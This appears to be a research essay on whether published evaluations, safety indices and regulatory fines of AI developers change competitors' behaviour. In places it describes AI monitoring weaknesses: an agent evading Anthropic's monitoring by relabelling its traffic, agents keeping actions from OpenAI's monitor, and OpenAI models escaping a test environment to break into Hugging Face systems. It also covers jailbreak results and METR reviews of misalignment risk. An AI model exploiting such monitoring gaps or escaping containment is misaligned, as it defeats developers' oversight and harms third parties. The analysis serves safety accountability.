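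| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

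The seven developers that appear in all three editions averaged 1.40 grade points in the first, 1.64 in the second and 1.47 in the third, a gain of less than a tenth of a point after a year of public grading. Small changes mean little here because the panel grew from six experts to eight and then shrank to seven, and each expert decides how much weight to give each question.

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell most of the way back, which a steady change in the company would be unlikely to produce. A change in how the panel treated Chinese law may explain some of the movement. The July 2025 report warned that its questions relied on habits of self-regulation that are less common in China. By December the reviewers were giving Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content.

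The decline at xAI has clearer causes. The company stopped answering the institute's survey, and answering it counts towards the grade. The 2026 edition also added questions about safety incidents and military use. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images, including images of minors.

Individual practices may be more informative than overall grades. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only developer that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after journalists revealed the policy's very restrictive terms. The Future of Life Institute told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to match OpenAI. By December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared details of their policies, and Anthropic had promised to publish its own soon. This is a plausible case of bad publicity about one company leading to better practice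 at others, through an evaluator's recommendation. All four companies were in the index, however, so it is not evidence about ungraded companies. The institute made the same recommendation to each of the three Chinese developers that December, but they still had no public whistleblowing policy in July 2026.

Developers also published fuller safety frameworks, which explain how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. The Future of Life Institute had told xAI in July 2025 to improve its draft framework, and xAI had published a formal one by December. In the index's section on these frameworks, Anthropic's grade rose from C to B− over the year and Meta's from D+ to C−. But many developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish such frameworks, and new laws in California and the European Union were starting to require them. The institute itself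 links the latest updates to approaching legal deadlines.

Grades for information sharing fell over the same year, from A− to B+ for Anthropic and from B to B− for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If public grading were the main influence, it would be odd for the best-known developers to improve their frameworks while becoming slightly less open about everything else. The pattern makes more sense if they were preparing for the new laws. However, the questions on information sharing also changed between editions, which may explain some of the drop.

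Each developer that joined the index after the first edition started in last place: DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. None of them seems to have used the earlier editions to prepare. Mistral had published no safety framework, even though both 2025 editions had described what the institute looks for in one. The institute added Mistral to represent Europe rather than because its models were among the most capable, so its low score is less surprising than it would be for a leading developer. But the institute publishes its questions and its advice to each company, so a developer could have acted on the easier parts before it was graded.

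### How much have developers copied from each other?

A developer can learn from a competitor's safety framework by reading it, without first getting a bad grade. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

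The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve documents for each criterion. That is three times the median and 20 percentage points higher than Anthropic's score. The combined score can exceed every company's own score because companies do well on different criteria. For example, if one company scored 60% and 0% on two criteria and another scored 0% and 60%, each would average 30%, but a company that copied both strengths would average 60%.

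| Part of the framework | Median | Score with every leading practice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The difference is largest for governance, which should be one of the easier things to copy. A company can appoint a senior executive for risk, or ask its internal auditors to check that staff follow the framework, without a scientific breakthrough. Yet only Anthropic described such an executive role in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Analysing the risks of new AI models is a less mature field, so even the best companies offer less for others to copy.

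These figures measure what developers have not copied. Developers may already have copied a good deal, since their frameworks share the same basic plan of setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and stating what happens when a model crosses them. The 54% is also probably a little too high, because some of the 780 individual scores must be too generous, and picking the best score on every criterion tends to pick those. The scores also cover only what companies put in writing, so a company gets no credit for good internal auditors if its framework doesn't mention them. Still, a 36-point gap between the median and the leading practices would be unlikely if companies quickly adopted whatever the best of them published.

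Seven companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that each company had kept its commitments by the end of 2024. Scores again varied widely, averaging 53%, with OpenAI on 83% and Apple on 13%. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, so later signers had not caught up by following their example. However, Apple had only had five months, and some of the commitments made little sense for companies that don't build large models.

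The weakest area was protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of a model. Eleven of the 16 companies published nothing showing they had kept this promise. When 13 developers were asked about the same subject for the Transparency Index in 2025, 8 disclosed their precautions, and Wan and colleagues say some did so for the first time because of the index. IBM went from no public evidence to a satisfactory answer, while Meta still had none. The two studies cover different companies and set different standards, but the improvement followed direct questions. Most of these companies had been able to read their competitors' promises for nearly two years.

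### Promises that depend on competitors

Developers do seem to have converged on making their promises conditional. In the 2026 Safety Index, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if a model became too dangerous. Some now say whether they pause would depend on what competitors were doing. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". If so, the retreat of the company with the highest grade had a harmful spillover, though the four may have been responding separately to the same commercial pressure.

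Developers have also weakened commitments other than their pledges to pause. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. This is consistent with the better grades for frameworks, because a company can add new sections while weakening old commitments. Developers' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Language models did most of the coding, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall shift towards weaker commitments.

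Competitors and evaluators who rely on a company's announcements will therefore tend to think its commitments are stronger than they are. This might help keep standards up for a while, since a company has less reason to loosen its own rules if it believes its rivals are still bound by theirs. But if a company has promised to hold back only as long as its competitors do, a published report that one of them has poor safeguards gives it a reason to relax its own.

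## What can other developers learn from findings published with consent?

The Transparency Index and the Safety Index don't need developers' consent, but they reveal little about how well a developer's internal safeguards work. To test those, an evaluator needs access to unreleased models, private records or staff, and a developer that grants this access can set conditions on what the evaluator publishes.

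### Who controls publication

Evaluators don't need a developer's permission or help to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, published results for models of this kind from DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But downloading a model doesn't let an evaluator see how its developer monitors it internally.

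Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, didn't name the models in its first published test results. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced these results, from tests of publicly available models that April. Even basic jailbreaks got past the models' safeguards. No developer had much to lose from a bad result, because customers couldn't tell which model to avoid. Other developers could still learn that the weakness was common and check their own models for it.

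The institute later named the models it tested. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the developers had let them test before release. The American testers got past Claude's safeguards in most of their attempts, so a developer that cooperates can still get an unflattering report.

Evaluators' findings also appear in system cards, where developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. The developer writes the card, so readers usually see the excerpts it has agreed to include. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has also had to submit some of its own reports to developers for approval.

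METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally. According to the report, the companies had no right to approve the final text, but they could redact any non-public information about themselves or withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These concessions probably made the companies more willing to take part, but a company has less reason to fear a bad result if nobody can compare it with its competitors.

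Anthropic has since created three levels of access, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute them in public. METR, at the top level, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Reuters had earlier reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets.

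### From no information to a detailed report

An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually at the developer's offices. METR piloted the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to handle the findings and focuses mainly on what each would do for public accountability. The last column of the table adds what a competitor might learn.

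| Option | What the public sees | What another developer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Nothing |
| A statement | The developer, the purpose and the dates | That a competitor allowed a review |
| A summary report | Main findings, limitations and recommendations | What kinds of weakness to look for |
| A detailed report | Methods, evidence and unresolved questions as well | How to test for the same weakness |

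Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and redact narrow categories of sensitive information, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluator would have the final say over the text and would tell readers whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish how it plans to act on the report's recommendations, or why it rejects them.

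Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed commercial sensitivity as one of the grounds for redaction. It may be the hardest ground to keep narrow. A training method is commercially sensitive because rivals could copy it, but so is evidence of a weak safeguard, in the sense that it could put off customers. Both may appear in the same paragraph.

Other developers can learn much less from a public summary than from a detailed report. METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents in July and August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. From the summary, other developers could learn that agents might have kept hundreds of actions out of the monitoring system, but they probably could not learn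 enough to repeat the test. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it had in use, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

More detail from Anthropic's pilot became public. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring covered only traffic that its systems labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. An agent could relabel its traffic by changing a single setting and so avoid the monitoring entirely. Any developer that read this could check its own systems for a similar flaw without hosting an evaluator.

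Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly for publishing evidence as well as verdicts. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Similarly, a competitor that knows an evaluator was satisfied, but not why, will struggle to decide whether the finding applies to its own models.

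### When does silence count against a developer?

A developer that can refuse publication might still agree to it if the unravelling argument from the first section holds. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed that argument in 1981.

Suppose the quality of developers' safety practices is spread evenly from 0 to 100. An evaluation measures it exactly, and each developer can publish the result or stay silent. If readers assume that silent developers are average, every developer above 50 will publish. Readers then realise that the silent ones average only 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain by publishing.

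Now suppose that only a share s of readers assumes the worst about silent developers and rates them at 0. The rest don't think about why a developer is silent and rate it at 50. The average rating of a silent developer is then

50 × (1 − s),

and any developer whose quality is below that number does better by saying nothing.

| Share of readers who assume the worst (s) | Average rating of a silent developer | True average of silent developers | Average of published results |
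|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | about 0 | 50 |
| 80% | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 20% | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| 0% | 50 | 25 | 75 |

If only 20% of readers are suspicious, a developer whose true quality is 10 gets an average rating of 40 by staying silent. The published results are also a biased sample, averaging 70 when the industry averages 50, so a developer at 60 would look below average despite being above it. This might encourage it to improve, but a legislator who sees the same results could conclude that the industry needs little attention.

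Experiments suggest that s is well below 100%. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player received a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal or withhold it, but not lie about it. A second player guessed the number. The first earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. In theory, everyone with a 2 or higher should reveal it, but players tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones, and many of those guessing guessed too high when the number was withheld. If a guesser treats silence as a 3, for example, the first player gains by hiding a 1 or a 2.

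Cinema audiences seem to make the same mistake. Studios sometimes withhold films from critics before release, usually because they expect bad reviews. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 American releases and found that withheld films earned 10% to 30% more at the domestic box office than otherwise similar films. Audiences also tended to be disappointed by the withheld films, which is consistent with their not having taken the lack of reviews as a warning.

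In laboratory games, players became more suspicious after repeated feedback about what the other player had hidden. Filmgoers also get feedback when they watch the film. An AI developer's customers rarely learn what was in an unpublished evaluation, so they have less chance to learn from experience. Large business customers and investors may be more suspicious than the public, but nobody seems to have measured how suspicious any of these groups are.

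To interpret a company's silence, readers also have to know that a review took place. If a company can withdraw from a review without any announcement, outsiders can't distinguish a company that disliked its results from one that the evaluator never approached. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would partly solve this problem. The developer could block the findings, but the public would still learn that a review had taken place, and when. Sceptical readers could then draw their own conclusions about why the findings were withheld.

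Developers may also have innocent reasons for staying silent. If publishing would reveal trade secrets that a developer values at 15 points on the quality scale, then with s at 20% the cutoff for publishing rises from 40 to 55. Some better-than-average developers would then stay silent, and weak ones could plausibly give the same reason for their own silence. Narrow redactions can therefore support unravelling, because a developer that can remove its trade secrets has less reason to withhold everything else.

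### What does a good finding do to competitors?

A good finding about one developer can reduce another's cost of complying, which is C in the formula from the first section. It doesn't change p, because it doesn't make the other developer expect a penalty. In that section's example, a competitor's method that cut the firm's compliance cost from $1.5 million to $0.7 million would bring it below the expected penalty of $0.8 million, so the firm would comply.

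A good finding also gives buyers something to compare other developers with, and may lead them to ask why those developers have published nothing. In the terms used earlier, it can raise both s and L, the loss from comparing badly.

Amodei uses a similar argument to justify building advanced AI at all. In a reply that Zvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he describes a "race to the top", in which a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises the standard for everyone. But the same reply describes competitors responding in the opposite way. Anthropic uses strict filters to prevent people from using its models to make biological weapons, and these also block some legitimate biologists. Amodei says competitors sometimes win customers by advertising more permissive models. Competitors can therefore learn from Anthropic both that strict filters are possible and that using them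 loses sales.

Competitors also don't adopt every practice they can read about, as the comparison of safety frameworks in the previous section showed. A good finding is more likely to spread a practice when competitors don't know how to do it than when they know how but don't want to pay for it.

Good findings could even make unnamed developers less careful. If one well-known developer gets a favourable review, politicians may feel less need to regulate and customers may stop asking questions, which would also benefit unreviewed developers. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that the science is too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe, but many readers will treat a good result as a certificate anyway.

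### Schemes that publicise good performers

Since 1982, OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, has publicly recognised workplaces with strong safety management and injury rates below their industry's average through its Voluntary Protection Programs. Members are exempt from routine planned inspections. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that membership had more than doubled in five years to over 2,000 sites, but that OSHA had not properly assessed whether the programme worked.

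A workplace needs a low injury rate to join, so members' low rates don't settle the question. They also don't show what happened at other workplaces. OSHA could in principle use the inspectors' time it saves on members to inspect other workplaces, which would raise violators' chance of getting caught, but with only 2,000 members among 8 million workplaces, this would make almost no difference.

The EPA's Performance Track, which ran from 2000 to 2009, offered publicity and fewer routine inspections to facilities that promised to go beyond what the law required. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash studied the programme and found that members were unusually willing to deal with regulators and local groups. They didn't find that members clearly performed better environmentally than similar facilities outside the programme. Likewise, AI developers that invite evaluators in may be more willing than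 others to deal with outsiders without being safer.

Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell have pointed out that comparing a scheme's members with non-members can also miss real benefits, because spillover shrinks the difference between the two groups. If non-members copied the members' cheap way of cutting pollution, the scheme could look like a failure. When a programme is national, the idea could have reached almost any firm used for comparison.

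The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has tried to help firms it hasn't audited. It audits organisations with their consent, and in 2024 it combined its audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools into a single report. The report contained almost 300 recommendations but did not link problems to particular companies. The audited companies accepted nearly all the recommendations in full. Unaudited companies could use the report as a checklist, but the regulator did not measure whether any did.

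None of these schemes provides a good estimate of its effect on firms outside it. The evidence that publicising good performers changes their competitors' behaviour is therefore much weaker than the evidence from OSHA's press releases about bad performers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful actions of their own accord. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 alongside an independent review by METR, which agreed with that conclusion. In its next report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development was also very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that claim.

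The review published on 20 October 2026 shows most clearly how much criticism a developer may tolerate. Anthropic had said that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

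Other developers can learn from this that a company can publish serious criticism of itself. They can't safely assume that the verdict applies to them, though. If the risk was low because Anthropic's models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a competitor with similar safeguards and a more capable model could face a much higher risk. Competitors also can't see all the evidence. Examples that Anthropic withheld from its public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so competitors know there was a problem but not exactly what it was.

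Anthropic's acceptance of this review also doesn't show what it would have done with a worse verdict, since the reviewers had agreed overall that the risk was low. Because the company could veto publication, readers can infer only that it preferred publishing this review to blocking it.

METR was less reassuring in its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Redactions limited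 how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow this progress.

Regulators may read that estimate as a warning, but rivals may conclude that they are falling behind and should also use more AI in their research, which METR would not want. Published findings about a developer's speed can therefore encourage a race even when the evaluator is trying to draw attention to the danger.

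### Did other developers follow?

Several companies have promised to give evaluators access. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them. Charnock and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators employee-like access, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. Anthropic signed in September, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

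All of this happened before METR published its October review, so the review can't have caused it. METR and Redwood published their findings on OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, two days after the review of Anthropic. They had finished that work in August, so it wasn't a competitor's quick response to the review.

METR's earlier work could have influenced Altman's promise, since the pilot at Anthropic in March showed that an embedded assessment was possible. But other events could also explain the timing. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices, so OpenAI had hosted evaluators before Altman made the promise. The White House was encouraging outside evaluation, and Illinois had passed a law that will require large developers to have annual independent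 audits. Altman may also have been responding to Amodei's essay, which was a competitor's announcement rather than an evaluation finding.

So many events happened within a few months that the order of the companies' promises is weak evidence of what caused them. The details of what they fix may be more informative. If another developer read about the relabelling flaw at Anthropic, searched its own monitoring for the same problem and reported fixing it, the fix would be hard to attribute to the White House or to the general mood of the industry.

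## Have regulators' actions against AI firms changed other AI firms?

European data protection regulators have been fining AI firms for several years, but nobody seems to have published a study of how other AI firms responded. Later cases offer some clues, because regulators found competitors doing things the regulators had already objected to at a better-known firm.

### Chatbots in Italy and Ireland

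Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in spring 2023. Within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The alleged breaches, listed in the later court judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), included training models without first identifying a legal basis, having an inadequate privacy policy and lacking any system to check users' ages.

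Any company that launched a chatbot in Italy after the ban could have known what the Garante would look for. Character Technologies launched an Italian version of Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, in April 2024. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the regulator found that the privacy notice stayed in English for more than a year and that the age check relied on users entering their own date of birth. In a test in April 2025, a user who gave an age of 15 could register, and the profiles of users who said they were minors were public by default.

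The company did improve, but the dates suggest that it was responding to the Garante's investigation of the company itself, which opened in November 2024. It made its first formal assessment of privacy risks that month, more than two years after launching the service. It appointed a representative in the EU in May 2025 and translated its privacy notice that August. In July 2026 the Garante fined it €158,000 and ordered further changes.

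The Garante also banned DeepSeek's chatbot, which Cross-Border Data Forum attributes to the Chinese company's failure to engage with the GDPR. The regulator took up these two cases because the companies fell short. Other companies may have read about the ChatGPT ban, added an age check and never appeared in a decision. The two cases therefore show that the ban didn't deter every firm, but they don't show how many firms it influenced.

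In June 2024, under pressure from the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The pause was public knowledge, but it wasn't enough to make X stop using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop permanently only after the same regulator took it to court that August.

### What other firms learn from an annulled fine

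A court in Rome annulled OpenAI's fine in March 2026 because of a jurisdiction dispute, without examining the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). OpenAI had set up an Irish company in February 2024. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases.

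The Cross-Border Data Forum credits regulatory pressure with persuading OpenAI and other large AI companies to establish themselves in Europe. That may be right, but an Irish office also protects a company from the other national regulators. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* argues that the system gives companies a reason to set up in one country. A competitor that studied the OpenAI case might therefore have decided to open a Dublin office before improving its age checks.

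An annulment should lower managers' estimate of p, the chance of punishment, as any rival's escape does, but the whole industry can read about an annulment. The effect should be greatest for firms in the same legal position as OpenAI. Character Technologies was in a different position because it had no EU office, so the one-stop shop did not protect it. The Garante fined it less than four months after the Rome ruling.

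Other annulments reduce the expected size of the fine without changing p. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court struck down a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon. It largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules but found that the regulator hadn't properly assessed fault and proportionality. Other firms could conclude that the conduct is still illegal but that a large fine for it may be overturned on appeal.

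### What if nobody pays?

Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, or about 0.4%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Companies don't have to pay until a court confirms the fine, and some of these cases could take years to finish, so the share eventually paid may be higher. But delay alone makes a fine cheaper. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $10 million fine paid in five years costs it about $6.2 million today.

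The formula from the first section can include this. Let c be the share of the fine that managers expect to pay. The expected cost of a breach is then

p × (cF + R),

where F is the fine and R the loss from publicity. The table uses the earlier example, with p at 5% and F at $10 million.

| | Firm expects to pay the fine | Firm expects never to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity would cost $30 million | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |
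| Publicity would cost nothing | $0.5 million | $0 |

A firm that never expects to pay a penalty has a reason to comply only if it cares about publicity. That reason would not be enough if compliance cost $1.8 million, although the firm would comply at that cost if it expected to pay.

Bad publicity may do little to deter Clearview AI. The company collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search tool to police and security agencies, which are less likely than consumers to leave because of a privacy scandal. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it a total of nearly €100 million. The Austrian privacy group noyb says Clearview AI hasn't paid, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. The company's database grew from more than 30 billion images in 2023, according to its own press release, to more than 60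 billion by May 2025, according to Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří*.

The fines therefore don't seem to have restrained the named firm. It is harder to tell how they affected similar firms. Lupa.cz describes PimEyes, a face search tool that anyone can use, as still available. Other companies may have dropped plans for a similar product, but researchers can't detect plans that were dropped quietly.

Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete its data on UK residents. A tribunal overturned both in 2023, but that December the information commissioner, John Edwards, still cited the deletion order as a warning to other companies that misuse AI (Infosecurity Magazine, 2023). A later ruling found that UK law did apply to Clearview, but the company was still fighting the case in October 2026. Clearview argues that a deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview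 AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). Other firms that depend on scraped data may therefore fear such an order more than a fine, if they think a regulator could enforce it.

Regulators and campaigners have also tried to reach Clearview through its customers and executives. When the Dutch regulator fined Clearview, it also warned Dutch companies that using the service was illegal, according to TRT World's *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces*. Dutch customers have offices and bank accounts in the Netherlands, so the regulator can punish them even if it can't collect from Clearview. Noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose Clearview's executives to prison. Either approach could also affect similar firms, because they would need European customers and their managers might want to travel to Europe.

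### Do data protection fines change firms that weren't fined?

There is more research on data protection in general. The most detailed study of unfined firms is about cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors for permission to track them. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used archived web pages to follow 11,364 websites in 30 European countries from 2018 to 2024. They checked whether banners had a button for rejecting all tracking cookies, which regulators say the law requires. The compliance rate rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. Regulators have fined very few websites over cookies, so nearly all of those that improved must have been unfined.

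Websites complied more where regulators had been more active. Compliance had a correlation of 0.42 with enforcement and 0.62 with official guidance, where 1 is a perfect match. Neither figure shows what caused the improvement. Countries where people care more about privacy may have both busier regulators and more careful websites, and regulators often publish guidance shortly before they start issuing fines. Toubiana also works for the French regulator, CNIL, whose actions the study covers. Still, guidance involves no named firms or penalties, so its higher correlation is a reason to doubt that fear of a fine explains most of the change.

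The companies that supply ready-made banners hardly responded to regulators. Dimova and colleagues had expected them to spread good practice, since one supplier could fix thousands of websites at once. Among the five most popular suppliers, one had a reject button on 55% of the pages that used its banner, and another on only 13%. Website owners chose to make most of the improvements themselves.

In December 2021 CNIL penalised Google and Facebook because their users could accept cookies more easily than refuse them. Google then changed its banner across the EU, and Dimova and colleagues report that other websites changed theirs after the ruling. CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* reports that, among the 1,000 most popular websites in France, the share placing more than six third-party cookies before the visitor had made a choice fell from 24% to 12% between January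 2021 and August 2022.

That is a fall of about 120 websites. But CNIL also sent 94 orders to organisations that broke the rules, after checking mainly popular sites. If most of the orders went to websites in the sample, they could explain much of the fall without any spillover. CNIL had no comparison group either, so the figures can't separate the effects of its orders, fines and new guidelines from changes that were happening anyway.

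A British study has a comparison group but measures hiring rather than compliance. In *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023) compared job adverts in the most exposed industries, those where the most firms had faced action from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), with adverts in other industries before and after two legal changes. After a 2015 reform made some fines easier to impose, the share of adverts asking for cybersecurity skills rose by 26% more in the exposed industries. After a 2018 law raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to at least £17.5 million, the difference grew to 52%.

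The ICO fined only about five businesses a year in the period the researchers used to measure exposure, so firms that had never been fined must have done most of the hiring. This is therefore the best evidence that a credible threat of data protection fines changes how other firms behave. However, the firms may have been responding to the new laws themselves, which they would have known about without reading about any penalties.

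The result for the 2015 reform is also puzzling. It applied to rules on electronic communications, which mostly concern nuisance marketing and cookies, and hiring a security specialist does little to prevent a fine for unwanted phone calls. Firms may have taken the reform as a sign that the ICO was getting tougher in general, or the exposed industries, which started with less demand for these skills, may have been catching up for another reason. Leaving out manufacturing also makes the 26% figure less robust. The 52% figure falls to 42% but remains robust.

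Tougher enforcement also seems to have discouraged some businesses from operating in the exposed industries, as fewer firms entered and more left. If violations fell because there were fewer firms, a regulator could mistake this for better conduct.

Firms may respond to news about competitors even when no one has been fined. Leiponen, Boroomand and Vasudeva (2022), in *Does the Market Value Attention to Data Privacy*, found that American companies wrote more about privacy in their annual reports when competitors had suffered a data breach or had to comply with the GDPR. Writing about privacy takes little effort, though, and the study doesn't show whether these companies treated people's data any better.

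*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) looked for a break in website traffic around CNIL's €50 million fine on Google in January 2019. Traffic was furthest below the level the researchers would otherwise have expected at about that time, but it had been falling since the GDPR took effect. The researchers concluded that they couldn't isolate the effect of the fine. Any large fine on an AI developer will be just as hard to study, because every competitor will hear about it at once.

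### The first months of the EU AI Act

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to a briefing on Mondaq, one set of requests, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the office. Developers that ignore a request or give misleading answers face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

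The duty to publish a summary of training data had applied since August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce it. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, as of March 2026. Four of the five summaries it reviewed from other developers met the legal standard, and the one for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, got top marks. Since a small public project could write a good summary, the work involved probably wasn't what stopped the leading developers from publishing theirs.

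It isn't clear how many companies have published summaries since August. Even a large increase among companies that received the regulator's letter wouldn't be evidence of spillover, because the regulator had contacted them directly. A better test would be whether companies that didn't receive a letter also published. There may be few of these to study, because the regulator wrote to more than 30 companies at once and was already talking to others.

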